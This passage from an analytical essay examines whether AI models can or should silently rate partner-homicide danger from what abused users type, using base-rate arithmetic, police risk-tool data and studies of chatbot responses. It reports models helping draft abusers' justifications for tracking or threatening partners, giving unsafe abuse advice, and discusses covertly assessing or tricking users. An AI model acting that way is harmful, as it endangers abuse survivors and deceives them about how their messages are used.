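Even a much more accurate instrument would give mostly false positives when homicide is rare. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, quote a calculation for a suicide scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If it screened everyone in the United States, where about 13 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, only 1.3% of its positive results would be correct. For an outcome that affects 1 person in 10,000, the figure would be about 1%. No instrument for partner homicide comes close to 99% sensitivity and specificity.

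A quick way to check such claims is to divide the sensitivity by 1 − specificity. The result, called the likelihood ratio, is the rate of flags among people who suffer the outcome divided by the rate among people who don't. For a rare outcome, a flag multiplies the risk by about that number. The Danger Assessment's ratio is 0.79 / 0.14, or 5.6, so a flag raises a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Machine learning has done only a little better for suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, found ratios of 6 to 10. In a population where 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, between 0.06% and 0.10% of the flags would be correct.

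The shortcut also works for a single danger sign. In Campbell's figures, about half of the women who were killed or nearly killed had been choked, compared with a tenth of the others, which gives a ratio of 5. Choking alone raises the estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000, almost as high as a flag from the whole form. The other questions mostly help to identify women in danger whose partners have never choked them. For the woman with the lease, who has already mentioned her throat, a full assessment might add little to what the assistant could tell her about that one fact.

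### Twelve thousand high-risk ratings in Dorset

Police records from Dorset, a county in the south of England, offer a rough check on this arithmetic. Chalkley and Strang (2017), in *Predicting Domestic Homicides and Serious Violence in Dorset*, found that officers using the DASH checklist had graded 12,301 cases as high risk over six years. Only 22 of those gradings, about 1 in 560, preceded a murder, an attempted murder or an assault intended to cause grievous harm. One of the 22 preceded a murder.

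The figures cover men as well as women, and some of the attackers were relatives rather than partners. Chalkley and Strang also warn that the protection a high grading brought may have prevented attacks. But even if it prevented nine out of every ten, the figure without that protection would still have been only about 1 in 56.

Officers had also assessed 67 of the 107 victims of these grave attacks beforehand, and had rated 45 of those 67 below high risk. Most of the assessed victims were therefore false negatives, even though most of the high ratings were false positives. Both errors can be common when an outcome is rare and the assessment predicts it poorly.

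### The same instrument, a different outcome

Near-lethal violence is much more common than homicide, so a high-risk rating is much more likely to be right when it predicts near-lethal violence. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues list a positive predictive value of 0.19 for the updated five-question DA-5. Given the tool's sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.53, Bayes' rule implies a base rate of about 13%.

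Among 1,000 women like those in that study, 130 would suffer a near-lethal attack. The DA-5 would flag 96 of them and 409 of the other 870, so about one in five of its 505 flags would be correct. The instrument in the million-woman example is more accurate, but only one in 1,800 of its flags is correct. An assistant that estimated a probability would have to be clear about which outcome it was estimating.

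A modestly accurate tool looks more useful when the outcome it detects is common. *Predicting the Risk of Intimate Partner Violence* (Chan, 2012) tested a five-factor tool on women from ordinary households in Hong Kong, about 8% of whom had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner in the past year. The tool flagged 74% of the women who had suffered such violence, and 16% of all the women it flagged had suffered it. It was identifying past violence, which is closer to recognising abuse than to predicting a killing.

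Spain's H-Scale, which predicts only killings, also has a published predictive value of 0.19. That value comes from data in which about 7% of cases were killings, hundreds of times the rate among abused women generally. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 4,800 of the women it flagged would be killed, rather than the one in five that 0.19 suggests.

The choice of sample can greatly change how often high ratings appear to precede potentially deadly offences. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, studied offenders in the Dyfed-Powys police area of Wales. Officers had given a high rating to 16 of the 62 who went on to commit a potentially deadly offence, and to 23 of the 432 with no further recorded incident. So 16 of the 39 high ratings in the study, or 41%, preceded a potentially deadly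 offence. But the 432 were sampled from about 9,200 such offenders. If officers rated the rest in the same way, about 490 of the 9,200 had high ratings, and the 41% falls to about 3%.

### Most killings follow violence, but little violence ends in killing

Some of the confusion about danger signs comes from reading a statistic backwards. Rumpf, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, cite earlier research in which partner violence preceded 67% to 75% of partner homicides. They also cite evidence that far fewer than 1% of cases of partner violence end in death. A history of violence is therefore a poor way to pick out future killers, even though most killers have one. (If the remaining killings really had no violence before them, the base rates above are also somewhat too high, because they count every murdered woman as previously abused.)

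Rumpf and colleagues were looking for a more specific warning sign. They use "leaking" to mean anything a person says or does that reveals thoughts or plans of an attack, such as telling a friend or buying a weapon. Leaking often comes before school shootings and terrorist attacks and is thought to be rare otherwise. A sign like that would have both high sensitivity and high specificity, which are needed to predict a rare outcome under Bayes' rule.

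They found 47 publications describing such behaviour before partner homicides, though none used the term. Killers had announced their intentions, in words or by threatening the victim with a weapon, in 16% to 97% of cases, depending on the study. Estimates ranged from 11% to 56% for earlier strangulation and from 4% to 71% for suicidal behaviour. The studies defined these behaviours differently and drew on different records, so the ranges are a poor guide to the true frequency. Some threats came a day before the killing and others up to two years before.

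Threats to kill a partner are far more common than killings. Rumpf and colleagues say that partner homicide research hasn't yet compared the threats people carried out with the ones they didn't. Researchers have done this for terrorism, and two tools based on the content of the threats could distinguish the two groups. Something similar might work for partner homicide, though nobody yet knows which words to look for. It would suit an assistant better than a checklist, because a user might quote her partner's exact words.

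### The week she plans to leave

All these probabilities are for a year, but the woman with the lease is leaving on Friday. Shortening the period lowers the predictive value further, because the instrument flags just as many women but fewer are killed in a week than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, and found about 77 false positives for every correct prediction of suicide over a year and about 4,600 over a single day.

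A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, spread evenly, is about 1 in 520,000 per week. Leaving can make a week much more dangerous than average. If it raised the risk fiftyfold (an invented figure), a woman's risk that week would be about 1 in 10,400, nearly as much as an average abused woman faces in a whole year. That probability is still very small, but it is a good reason to mention the danger of leaving.

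### Nobody knows the base rate among chatbot users

To estimate the probability that her partner will kill her, an assistant would need data on how often partners kill the people who confide in it. That rate is probably lower than among women who call the police, because some users will be describing insults, a marriage that ended ten years ago, or a friend's relationship. In the US survey, 34% of women had experienced partner violence or stalking at some point in their lives. Counting all of them as abused would lower the yearly base rate of partner homicide to about 1 in 35,000.

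It could also be higher for some users. A person who asks how to get off a shared lease may be about to leave, and someone who has never called the police is not necessarily safe. Eight of the 11 people murdered in Dorset had no earlier contact with the police over domestic abuse. Thornton (2011), in *Predicting Serious Domestic Assaults and Murder in the Thames Valley*, found no recorded contact in 55% of the serious and fatal cases there. In the US data, Rowh and Jack found police contact in the previous year for only 14.7% of the suspects. Some of the people who don't appear in police records may well have told a chatbot about the abuse.

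Homicide rates also vary within a country. In the study by Rowh and Jack, Black women made up about 13% of the US population but 30% of the women killed by partners. An assistant usually doesn't know a user's race, and if it did, a developer would have to decide whether it should use that information.

An assistant that assumes the wrong base rate may still rank users correctly by risk, but the probabilities it gives will be wrong. Suppose an assistant learned from women like those in the DA-5 study and gives every flagged user a 19% chance of a near-lethal attack. If only 1% of its users face such an attack, and the danger signs work equally well for them, the correct figure is about 1.6%, so the assistant overstates the risk about twelvefold.

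Statisticians can correct this when they know what happened to people. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* describes how researchers adapted OxRec, a tool for predicting violent crime, for use in the Netherlands. They kept the effect of each risk factor and adjusted the overall probabilities to fit Dutch outcomes, using records on more than 15,000 people. A chatbot developer has no such records. When a user stops writing, the developer can't tell whether she is safe, has changed phones or is dead, and finding out would require linking private chats to police and death records.

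### Has anyone checked the probabilities?

Calibration studies exist for other kinds of violence, including the Saskatchewan study of the ODARA. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk* (Yu, Molero and colleagues, 2023) tested calibration on a much larger group, 27,456 people arrested for domestic violence in Sweden. Its model predicted 4% to 22% more violent reoffenders than there were. The model used national records of convictions, diagnoses and employment, which an assistant doesn't have.

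Those results are good, but violent reoffending is common. About 6% of the people used to build the model committed another violent crime within a year. Partner homicide is hundreds of times rarer, and the review by Garcia-Vergara and colleagues gives no calibration results for any of the eight instruments designed to predict it. It reports how well the instruments distinguish cases from non-cases, and predictive values that depend on each study's sample. The Danger Assessment's risk bands don't come with probabilities.

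Checking these risk estimates would take a very large study. If a flagged woman's risk is 1 in 1,800, researchers would have to follow 18,000 flagged women for a year to expect ten deaths, and the actual number could easily be five or fifteen by chance.

One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, could hide the problem. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. But a score can be low simply because the event is rare. Yu and colleagues report 0.05 for violent reoffending within a year, while giving everyone the same 6% probability would score about 0.056. They made this kind of comparison themselves, and their model did better. For homicide at 1 in 10,000, an assistant that told every woman she had no chance of being killed would score 0.0001. A developer could truthfully publish that score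 even though the assistant couldn't identify any woman in danger.

### A 23-fold difference in risk

Defenders of danger estimates can reasonably reply that a high-risk rating is informative despite its low positive predictive value, and that small probabilities can matter a great deal when the outcome is death. In the million-woman example, a flagged woman's risk is about 23 times an unflagged woman's, and the flagged group contains 14% of the women but 79% of the deaths. Reaching 79 of the women who would be killed means contacting 140,000 women with the instrument, or about 790,000 chosen at random without it.

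The Welsh study gives the reply some support from real cases. High ratings were about five times as common before deadly violence as among offenders with no further incident, and the AUC was 0.67. The force had trained its officers, and control-room staff checked police records for them, so DASH may do better when people use it with care. But the comparison group contained only people with a single recorded incident, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

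Even when one group's risk is many times another's, most predictions based on that difference can be wrong. Teismann and colleagues describe a study in which people who thought about death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as people who never did. Their risk was 10 in 3,000 rather than 1 in 3,000, so 99.7% of them did not die by suicide. Teismann and colleagues accept that such differences may help health systems direct prevention towards groups at higher risk, but they object to using them for high-stakes decisions about one patient.

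An assistant falls somewhere between those two uses. It talks to one person at a time, but its developer sets a rule for everyone who discloses abuse and can reasonably ask how that rule would affect a million of them. The 23-fold figure is the most favourable one available. At the accuracy found in later tests of the Danger Assessment, a flagged woman's risk is only three to five times an unflagged woman's, and reaching that ratio requires flagging around 40% of all the women. Whether even the 23-fold ratio justifies a different answer depends on whether that answer helps the 79 women, whether it harms the 140,000 others, and what happens to the 21 who get the calmer reply.

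## Whether danger can be read from what people type

The Danger Assessment's accuracy figures come from interviews that covered all of its questions, but an assistant has only what the user typed. To rate the danger behind the message about the lease, it has to find the danger signs in the text, decide what to assume about everything she left out, and turn the result into a level of risk. Language models already find abuse in text fairly well. The missing facts are the harder problem, because even a much better model can't recover them from the message.

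### The lease message on a five-question form

The DA-5 is the short version of the Danger Assessment for health care, and few tested instruments need less information. Researchers later revised it to include a question about strangulation. FutureLearn's *Danger assessment tools* reproduces the revised questions for health workers, and the table applies them to the lease message.

| Question (shortened) | What she wrote | Answer |
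|---|---|---|
| Has the violence increased over the past year? | Nothing | Unknown |
| Has he used a weapon on you or threatened you with one? | Nothing | Unknown |
| Do you believe he is capable of killing you? | Nothing | Unknown |
| Does he ever try to choke you? | He "grabbed my throat last week" | Yes |
| Is he violently and constantly jealous? | Nothing | Unknown |

The form has no question about separation, so her plan to leave on Friday doesn't change her score. With one "yes" and four unknown answers, her true score could be anything from 1 to 5, and the usual cut-off is 3.

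Suppose each of the four unknown answers is as likely to be "yes" as "no". Of the 16 equally likely combinations, 11 include at least two more "yes" answers, enough to reach the cut-off, so she would have a 69% chance of counting as high risk. If each answer had only a 30% chance of being "yes", her chance would be 35%. Both figures treat the answers as independent, but a man who has threatened her with a knife is also more likely to be violently jealous. The message doesn't show which figure is closer.

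The four answers she hasn't given could nearly triple her estimated risk. *Validation and Adaptation of the Danger Assessment-5* (2017) describes a test on women whom police recruited at domestic violence calls. Of 1,081 women, 619 gave a second interview, on average seven months later. For severe or near-lethal violence, the original form and the updated form, which adds the strangulation question, both had an AUC of 0.68. In a group where 13% suffer a near-lethal attack, the updated form's published sensitivity and specificity imply a risk of about 19% for a woman at or above the cut-off and about 7% for a woman below it.

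A health worker who had only that one "yes" would have good reason to ask more questions. FutureLearn suggests following a single "yes" with a fuller tool, such as the 20-question form, and acting immediately on four or five "yes" answers.

Even her one "yes" is incomplete, because the woman with the lease doesn't say whether last week was the first time or whether she passed out. *Accounting for Multiple Nonfatal Strangulation in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment* explains that the worst health effects seem to follow strangulation that is repeated or alters consciousness, and that strangulation may leave no visible injury. Its researchers used data from the same number of women, 619, to add a question about this to the full Danger Assessment.

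### When silence counts as "no"

The easiest way to score an incomplete message is to count the danger signs it contains, but this treats every sign it doesn't mention as a "no". Paper forms can have the same flaw. Some copies of the Lethality Screen, the 11-question police form, have a "not answered" box, but ticking it adds nothing towards a high rating. A single "yes" about a weapon, a threat to kill or the victim's belief that he might kill her is enough for a high rating, and the lease message mentions none of these.

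An assessment based only on what people type could miss many women who are in danger. Suppose, for illustration, that women mention each danger sign that applies to them half the time, independently of the others. A woman with three of the DA-5's five signs reaches the cut-off only if she mentions all three, which has a 1 in 8 chance of happening. The chance is 5 in 16 for a woman with four signs and 1 in 2 for a woman with all five.

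Among 100 women whose partners will nearly kill them, the updated DA-5 would flag 74 if all of them answered every question. If 32 of those 74 have three signs, 32 have four and 10 have five, an assistant that counted silence as "no" would flag 4, 10 and 5 women from these groups, or 19 in all. It would miss the other 55 only because of what they left out.

False alarms would also fall. When every question is answered, the form flags 47% of the women who don't suffer such an attack. If their scores are spread the same way, the assistant would flag about 12% of them. A developer who tracked only false alarms would think the system had improved.

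Lowering the cut-off to 1 would identify most of the missed women, but the assistant would then flag anyone who mentioned a single danger sign instead of weighing signs together.

A better model doesn't solve this either. In the example, a model that recognised 90% of the danger signs in a message would pick up 45% of the signs that applied to the user, and one that recognised all of them would pick up 50%.

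### Estimating without the missing answers

A more careful system would treat unanswered questions as unknown instead of scoring them as "no". It would start from the base rate and adjust it for what she did write. If she wrote that her partner had choked her, the system would multiply the risk by about five, as Campbell's figures imply, and assume that her other risk factors were average for women whose partners have choked them.

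This removes the bias towards low ratings, but the resulting estimate reflects little beyond the fact that he choked her. Inferring that he is probably jealous too would add nothing, because the fivefold figure already averages over all men who choke their partners, jealous or not. Every user who mentioned being choked and no other danger sign would get the same estimate, so the assistant could give them all the same warning without estimating anything.

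Defenders of silent assessment could answer that a message contains more than the items on a form. Her choice of words, or the way she writes about Friday, might be linked to danger in ways no questionnaire covers, and language models are good at finding such patterns. This is possible, but to show it, researchers would need messages from many people and would need to know what later happened to them. The tests of language models described below don't include such data.

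What she leaves out could also be informative, but only if the reason for the omission is known. A blank answer about choking was a warning sign in the Manchester police data, but those blanks were on a form that an officer was supposed to go through with the victim. Nobody has asked the woman with the lease about guns, and they are irrelevant to her notice period. A model trained to interpret blanks on police forms would probably misinterpret her silence about guns.

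### Models disagree about where abuse begins

Even early models could recognise abuse when people described it plainly. In *Exploring the efficacy of ChatGPT in understanding and identifying intimate partner violence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 500 online forum posts about partner violence and 80 about non-violent family tension. It identified partner violence correctly in 91.2% of cases, and most of its mistakes came from the platform's content policies or from nuances of context. But the people posting about abuse had gone to a forum for help with it, so they had probably described it more directly than someone asking about a tenancy would.

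In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit, choosing ones whose writers might not yet think of their relationship as abusive. They produced four versions of each post, changing only the genders of the writer and the partner. Four models then judged whether each version described partner violence.

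An OpenAI model (the paper names the version inconsistently) found violence in 15% of the posts where both people were women, Grok 3 in 16%, Gemini 3 in 36% and Llama 4 in 40%. The researchers had no expert judgements to compare these with, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. They also counted only a clear "yes", so a model that often answered "unclear" would seem to detect less violence. Still, the models differed widely on whether there was any abuse at all, which is an easier question than whether it might turn lethal.

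The models' answers also varied with gender. The OpenAI model found violence in 17% of the posts when a man wrote about a male partner, but in 12% when he described the same behaviour by a woman. All four models were less likely to answer "yes" for a male writer if his partner was female. Gemini's answers seemed to vary least with gender, but its published rates for two women and for two men are identical in all ten categories, which suggests an error in the data.

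If a silent danger rating had the same bias, a man afraid of his wife could get a calmer reply than a woman who typed the same words, and neither would find out. The study can't show how large the bias would be for the most serious danger signs, because the models found physical abuse in only about 2% to 6% of the posts.

A model's response can also depend on how the relationship is described. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems to write messages in which an abuser justifies tracking, harassing or threatening someone online. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of these requests. In 300 pairs of requests that differed only in who the victim was, one complied 4.4 times as often for a partner as for a stranger or acquaintance, and the other 10.8 times as often. These multiples don't describe ordinary use, because Lyu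 and colleagues had favoured requests that models were already more likely to fulfil. Writing excuses for an abuser is also a different task from reading a survivor's message. Still, the result is a reason to check whether models treat the same conduct as less serious when it comes from a partner.

### A threat the reply doesn't name

Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, gave six models statements that psychologists considered unmistakably high-risk. One category was domestic violence, with the example "He says he'll kill me if I leave". Claude 3.7 explicitly named the danger in every scored reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 out of 1 on this measure, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.67, and ChatGPT, Grok and Llama all scored below 0.5.

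These scores combine domestic violence with suicide, psychosis and other crises, so they don't show how each model handled partner violence. A low score also doesn't prove that a model missed the danger, because a reply that only listed a crisis line counted as not naming the danger. The model might have recognised the threat and not mentioned it, or it might have attached a phone number to any message that sounded distressed. A user can't tell which happened, and under implicit danger triage she never could.

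### Police reports and court files

Researchers have more experience finding danger signs in official documents. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) applies language models to police narratives and cites earlier work by Karystianis and colleagues, who used text mining to find types of abuse and injuries in domestic violence reports. People have also scored risk instruments from paperwork alone. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues list a Canadian study in which Storey and Hart applied the Danger Assessment and several other tools to court service files on 100 cases.

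Success with such documents wouldn't carry over easily to a chat. An officer writes a report after asking questions, and a case file may hold statements from several people. The user who asked about her lease had no reason to include most of what an officer would record.

### Rating severity in 50 case summaries

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the rating itself. They used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to study suicide, substance misuse and partner violence. For partner violence, they surveyed 36 women and 14 men about past abuse. For safety, they excluded anyone whose abuse was continuing.

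Each participant answered questions about the kinds of abuse, how often it happened and any injuries, and rated the highest risk they had faced as none, low, medium or high. The researchers then turned each person's answers into a short case summary in the present tense, using GPT-4 to help with the style. Both models had to name the type of risk, rate its severity and suggest what to do.

The models recognised partner violence in all 50 summaries. GPT-4 gave the same severity rating as the participant in 88% of cases and Claude in 86%, which is 44 and 43 of the 50. With so few cases, GPT-4's underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 76% and 94%. (Vowels and colleagues also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, as 0.90 and 0.88. Ordinary kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so these are presumably weighted versions that give credit for near misses.)

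The article doesn't break down the six or seven mismatches into overestimates and underestimates of danger. Overestimates might cause some needless worry, but underestimates are the errors a silent system most needs to avoid.

The summaries also made the task much easier than reading a chat. In one, a 22-year-old called Louise has a partner who isolates her, monitors her movements, pushes her, coerces her into sex and takes her earnings. She doesn't believe her life is in immediate danger. This summary contains far more facts than the lease message. It also includes Louise's own opinion of her danger, which is a strong hint about the rating the model is supposed to match.

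Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that real disclosures are more fragmented than tidy, single-problem cases, and that perfect recognition in those cases is only a baseline. When they later showed participants the summaries of their own experiences, the partner violence group gave the summaries an average accuracy rating of 3.44 out of 5. About 90% of that group agreed with the actions the models suggested, and 74% felt understood.

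### Matching a survivor's rating is not predicting harm

The study tested how well models could match people's own views of their past danger. Vowels and colleagues say they did not test prediction. Everyone they surveyed had survived, and nobody tracked what happened to them afterwards. The ratings also covered risk to "emotional or physical well-being", so a participant could reasonably choose "high" for years of humiliation by a partner who was never likely to kill them.

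Survivors' own judgements are also an imperfect guide. In the study by Roehl and colleagues, the women's ratings predicted severe reassault with a modest AUC of 0.61. A model that reproduced those ratings exactly would have the same AUC.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and their developers have since replaced both several times. Current models would probably match the ratings more often and might handle untidy messages much better. But even raising agreement from 88% to 100% would only match what survivors believed. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 20-turn conversations, but only on suicide.

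### Missing warnings, even when the model knows about the abuse

A danger rating helps only if the assistant then gives good advice. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested the advice that chatbots give, without asking them to detect anything. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 that the user was a victim of partner abuse and that her safety came first. They also tested Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for survivors. The questions came from online forums and published research and were about problems such as spyware, hijacked accounts and hidden trackers.

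Experts rated 268 answers, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other three. They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest. The answers were often unsafe because of what they left out. The researchers counted 88 missing warnings that collecting evidence could tip off the abuser, and 80 that changing a device or account could make him escalate. Some of the 114 survivors who reviewed answers raised the same concern about escalation.

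The models could have given those warnings without estimating the individual user's danger. They already had information about the abuse and only needed to apply the general point that an abuser may become more dangerous when he loses control. That point also applies to leaving on Friday. One well-written safety message could include it for everyone, so these failures are a better argument for improving the standard advice than for adding a hidden rating.

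The study has limits. Prakash and colleagues used models without extended reasoning, tried only a few prompts and scored one reply to each question. They also bypassed the opening questions that Ruth and Aimee normally ask, so the results may understate how well those two do when they can find out more first.

*Empathy, bias, and data responsibility* (2025) looked at whether chatbots respond to urgency. The researchers put 16 questions to ChatGPT, a small Llama model and AinoAid, ranging from general questions about abuse to questions about the aftermath of an attack. They had instructed ChatGPT and Llama to activate emergency protocols if the models detected a threat to life. None of the three chatbots adjusted its empathetic tone to how urgent the situation seemed.

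Silent danger assessment depends on the assistant changing its answer when the danger is greater, and these chatbots didn't even change their tone. A steady tone may suit a frightened user, though, and the content of a reply matters more. The study's numerical scores are a weaker guide to quality, because longer answers and more emojis raised them. Some of the survivors in Prakash and colleagues' survey found the chatbots' answers "overwhelmingly long".

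### Follow-up questions and earlier chats

The best answer to the problem of missing facts is that an assistant can ask follow-up questions. In the lease example, two more "yes" answers would bring the user to the DA-5's cut-off, and three "no" answers would mean she couldn't reach it. Settling this would therefore take two to four questions and perhaps a minute or two.

Vowels and colleagues built a system that asks such questions. Users first talk to Amanda, a relationship support chatbot based on GPT-4o. A second model monitors the conversation, and if it detects a possible risk, a third takes over and asks a fixed list of questions. The 11 questions for partner violence draw on eight existing tools, including DASH and HITS. Research assistants played 40 users, 10 of them in abusive relationships. The users began with everyday complaints and brought up the risk a few turns later.

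All 40 conversations reached a proper ending, and the system asked 95% of the required questions about partner violence. In one case, after the user said "I don't feel safe in my relationship", the chatbot turned to what might help the user feel safer and skipped some of the questions. That was a humane response, but it left someone who had just said they felt unsafe with an incomplete assessment. Vowels and colleagues recommend that the software check that every required question has an answer before moving on.

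These results show that a 2024 model could conduct most of a structured interview. The researchers scored whether it asked the questions and how well it talked, not whether it judged the danger correctly. The research assistants also had prepared answers and no reason to be frightened, misunderstand a question or leave. When the system found a clear risk, it was designed to display contact details and end the conversation, so the woman with the lease would have lost the help she came for.

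Asking also removes most of the secrecy, because a user who reads a question about weapons knows the assistant is thinking about her safety. The assistant could disguise some questions as part of the lease advice, such as whether her abuser knows she is moving out or whether he will be at home on Friday. But no ordinary question about a tenancy would reveal whether he has threatened her with a knife, and tricking her into an assessment would be worse than making one from what she chose to write. Follow-up questions therefore support assessing danger with her knowledge much more than assessing it silently.

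Earlier chats suit a silent system better because the user has already written them. They could be especially useful for the question about escalation, since a year of dated messages might show the same kind of pattern as Campbell's calendar without relying on anyone's memory.

The record would have gaps, though. If she stopped writing because he had started checking her phone, those months would look peaceful. Some messages might be about a friend, or come from someone else who uses the account. An assistant can't resolve these doubts without asking her. If it is safe for her to read the reply, the assistant could point out that she mentioned him shoving her in March and again in June, and ask whether things are getting worse.

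## What missed danger and false alarms cost

An assistant that silently rated the danger to the woman with the lease could underestimate or overestimate it. The harm from either error depends on what she, her partner or a professional does next, and researchers have studied some of those actions much more closely than others.

### A calm reply to a woman in danger

A low rating could make people less careful. The closest real cases come from VioGén, the system Spanish police use to rate risk. On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that she told the police he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and he killed her that year. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, cites a review of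 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been rated as negligible or low risk.

That count can't show how much harm the low ratings did, because it leaves out how many surviving women had the same ratings. In Spain, a low rating could do harm by reducing the protection a woman gets. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that police use the rating to decide how to allocate protection, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says some officers rely on it blindly. An assistant can't withhold police protection. Its low rating could do harm only if it led to a calm reply that reassured the woman, and whether that happens is conjecture.

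A low rating can also remove a warning she would otherwise have seen, regardless of how she reacts to the reply. If the standard reply includes a sentence about strangulation and the assistant drops it for women it rates as low risk, 21 of the 100 women who will be killed in the million-woman example will never see it. It is unknown how many of the 21 the sentence would have saved.

The third route is unsafe advice. An assistant that mistook the lease message for an ordinary break-up might suggest talking things over with him or giving him notice of the move. Nobody has counted how often such advice leads to an attack, but there is good evidence that the time around leaving is dangerous. *Post-separation abuse*, a review, estimates that 44% of the women killed in Campbell's study had separated from their partners. Spearman (2026), a nurse scientist who studies these killings, says about half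 of murders of women by partners happen during or after an attempt to leave, or during family court proceedings.

Spearman also writes that women who leave a controlling man are nine times as likely to be murdered. *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, by Campbell, Webster and colleagues, has a matching figure, but it compares women who left a highly controlling abuser with women who stayed with a less controlling one. Women who stayed with a highly controlling man already had 2.9 times the odds of being killed that the comparison group had, so leaving roughly tripled their odds, as it did for women with less controlling partners. Some of that increase may arise because women leave when the violence is getting worse, and it doesn't show that staying is safer in the long run.

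Chatbots have given advice that ignores this kind of danger. Prakash and colleagues found 19 answers that told survivors to secure the home wifi when the abuser evidently lived there too. Another 33 lacked a warning about acting while spyware or cameras might be running. These answers would be unsafe for nearly anyone living with an abuser, regardless of how the assistant rated their danger.

### An urgent reply to a woman who didn't need one

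A false alarm can plausibly frighten her, though how much is hard to measure. It might also push her to leave earlier than she planned. Suppose she has arranged for her brother to pick her up on Friday, when her partner is at work, but an urgent reply persuades her to go tonight, while her partner is at home. The evidence on separation makes this a serious possibility, but no study has tested whether a chatbot's warning makes anyone leave in a hurry.

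There is much more research on unwanted contact with the police or child protection. In most products, an assistant can't report anyone itself, but it can send an abused person to someone who is required to report. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* that most US states require health workers to report injuries from partner violence, and that only four of those states let the patient refuse. Most states also have child abuse laws that count a child's exposure to domestic violence as harm.

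Lippy and colleagues surveyed 2,462 survivors who were waiting to chat with the National Domestic Violence Hotline. About a third had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared being reported. Among the roughly 8% who had been reported, 51% said the report made things much worse and 2% said it made them much better. They described partners who retaliated, police who did nothing and authorities who took children away. *There's no one I can trust*, a collection of survivors' accounts of being reported, includes a false alarm by a human assessor, a hotline operator whose response to a caller's anxiety attack led to "armed police presence".

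*Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar, 2025), a smaller study in Norway, found more positive results. Of 39 people whose cases a professional had reported, 64% said they were better off overall, though about 42% also described negative consequences, such as continued threats. Some said that dealing with services had helped them see how severe the violence was.

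The difference is probably due in large part to who took part. The American survey questioned people waiting for a hotline chat, who still needed help, so it would have missed many whose abuse ended after a report. The Norwegian participants were recruited through shelters, police and treatment services. Nearly all had left the abusive relationship, and 33 of the 39 had agreed to at least one report. Police contact may well protect some women, since Campbell and colleagues found that a previous arrest for domestic violence was associated with odds of murder about a third as high. A danger rating doesn't show which of these outcomes a particular woman would get, but she may have a fair idea, especially if she has called the police before.

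The survey also offers indirect evidence that an alarming reply could lead a survivor to end the conversation. When a helper warned survivors that the law might require a report, 61% changed what they shared. Of those who did, about a third held back or misrepresented what had happened, and more than a fifth stopped seeking help. A warning about strangulation carries no legal threat, so it might drive away far fewer people.

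### If he reads the reply

*Considerations of using AI chatbots for Domestic Violence Support*, a page from the domestic violence service Next Step, warns that her partner may also find the message and any safety plan in it. Monitoring is common, and more than 85% of US domestic violence practitioners have worked with clients who faced abuse through technology, according to studies that Prakash and colleagues cite. No one knows how often partners read survivors' chats with an assistant.

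He could already learn about Friday from her message, but a reply that opens by calling him a likely killer and then explains how to leave without him knowing gives him more to react to.

This harm falls most heavily on the women in most danger. A highly controlling man is more likely to kill his partner, and presumably also more likely to go through her phone. A high rating is therefore a reason both to warn her and to be careful about what appears on the screen. The assistant needs to know whether he can read the conversation before it decides how much to write, and it could ask this of every user who mentions abuse.

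### When a rating should change the answer

A simple rule brings these costs together. The assistant should take an action, such as adding a sentence or urging a phone call, when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *e* is the share of that harm the action prevents, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *c* is the burden on each person who receives the action. Unlike the formula that defenders of triage can use, this one also counts the burden on women in danger, since they too have to read the sentence or make the call.

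Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* shows that the action is worth taking when *p* is above a threshold of *c* / (*e* × *L*). At the Danger Assessment's best published accuracy, and with 1 abused woman in 10,000 killed each year, a flagged woman's risk was about 1 in 1,800 and an unflagged woman's about 1 in 41,000. The rating changes whether a woman should get the action only when the threshold lies between these two risks. If the threshold is above both, neither woman should get the action, and if it is below both, both women should.

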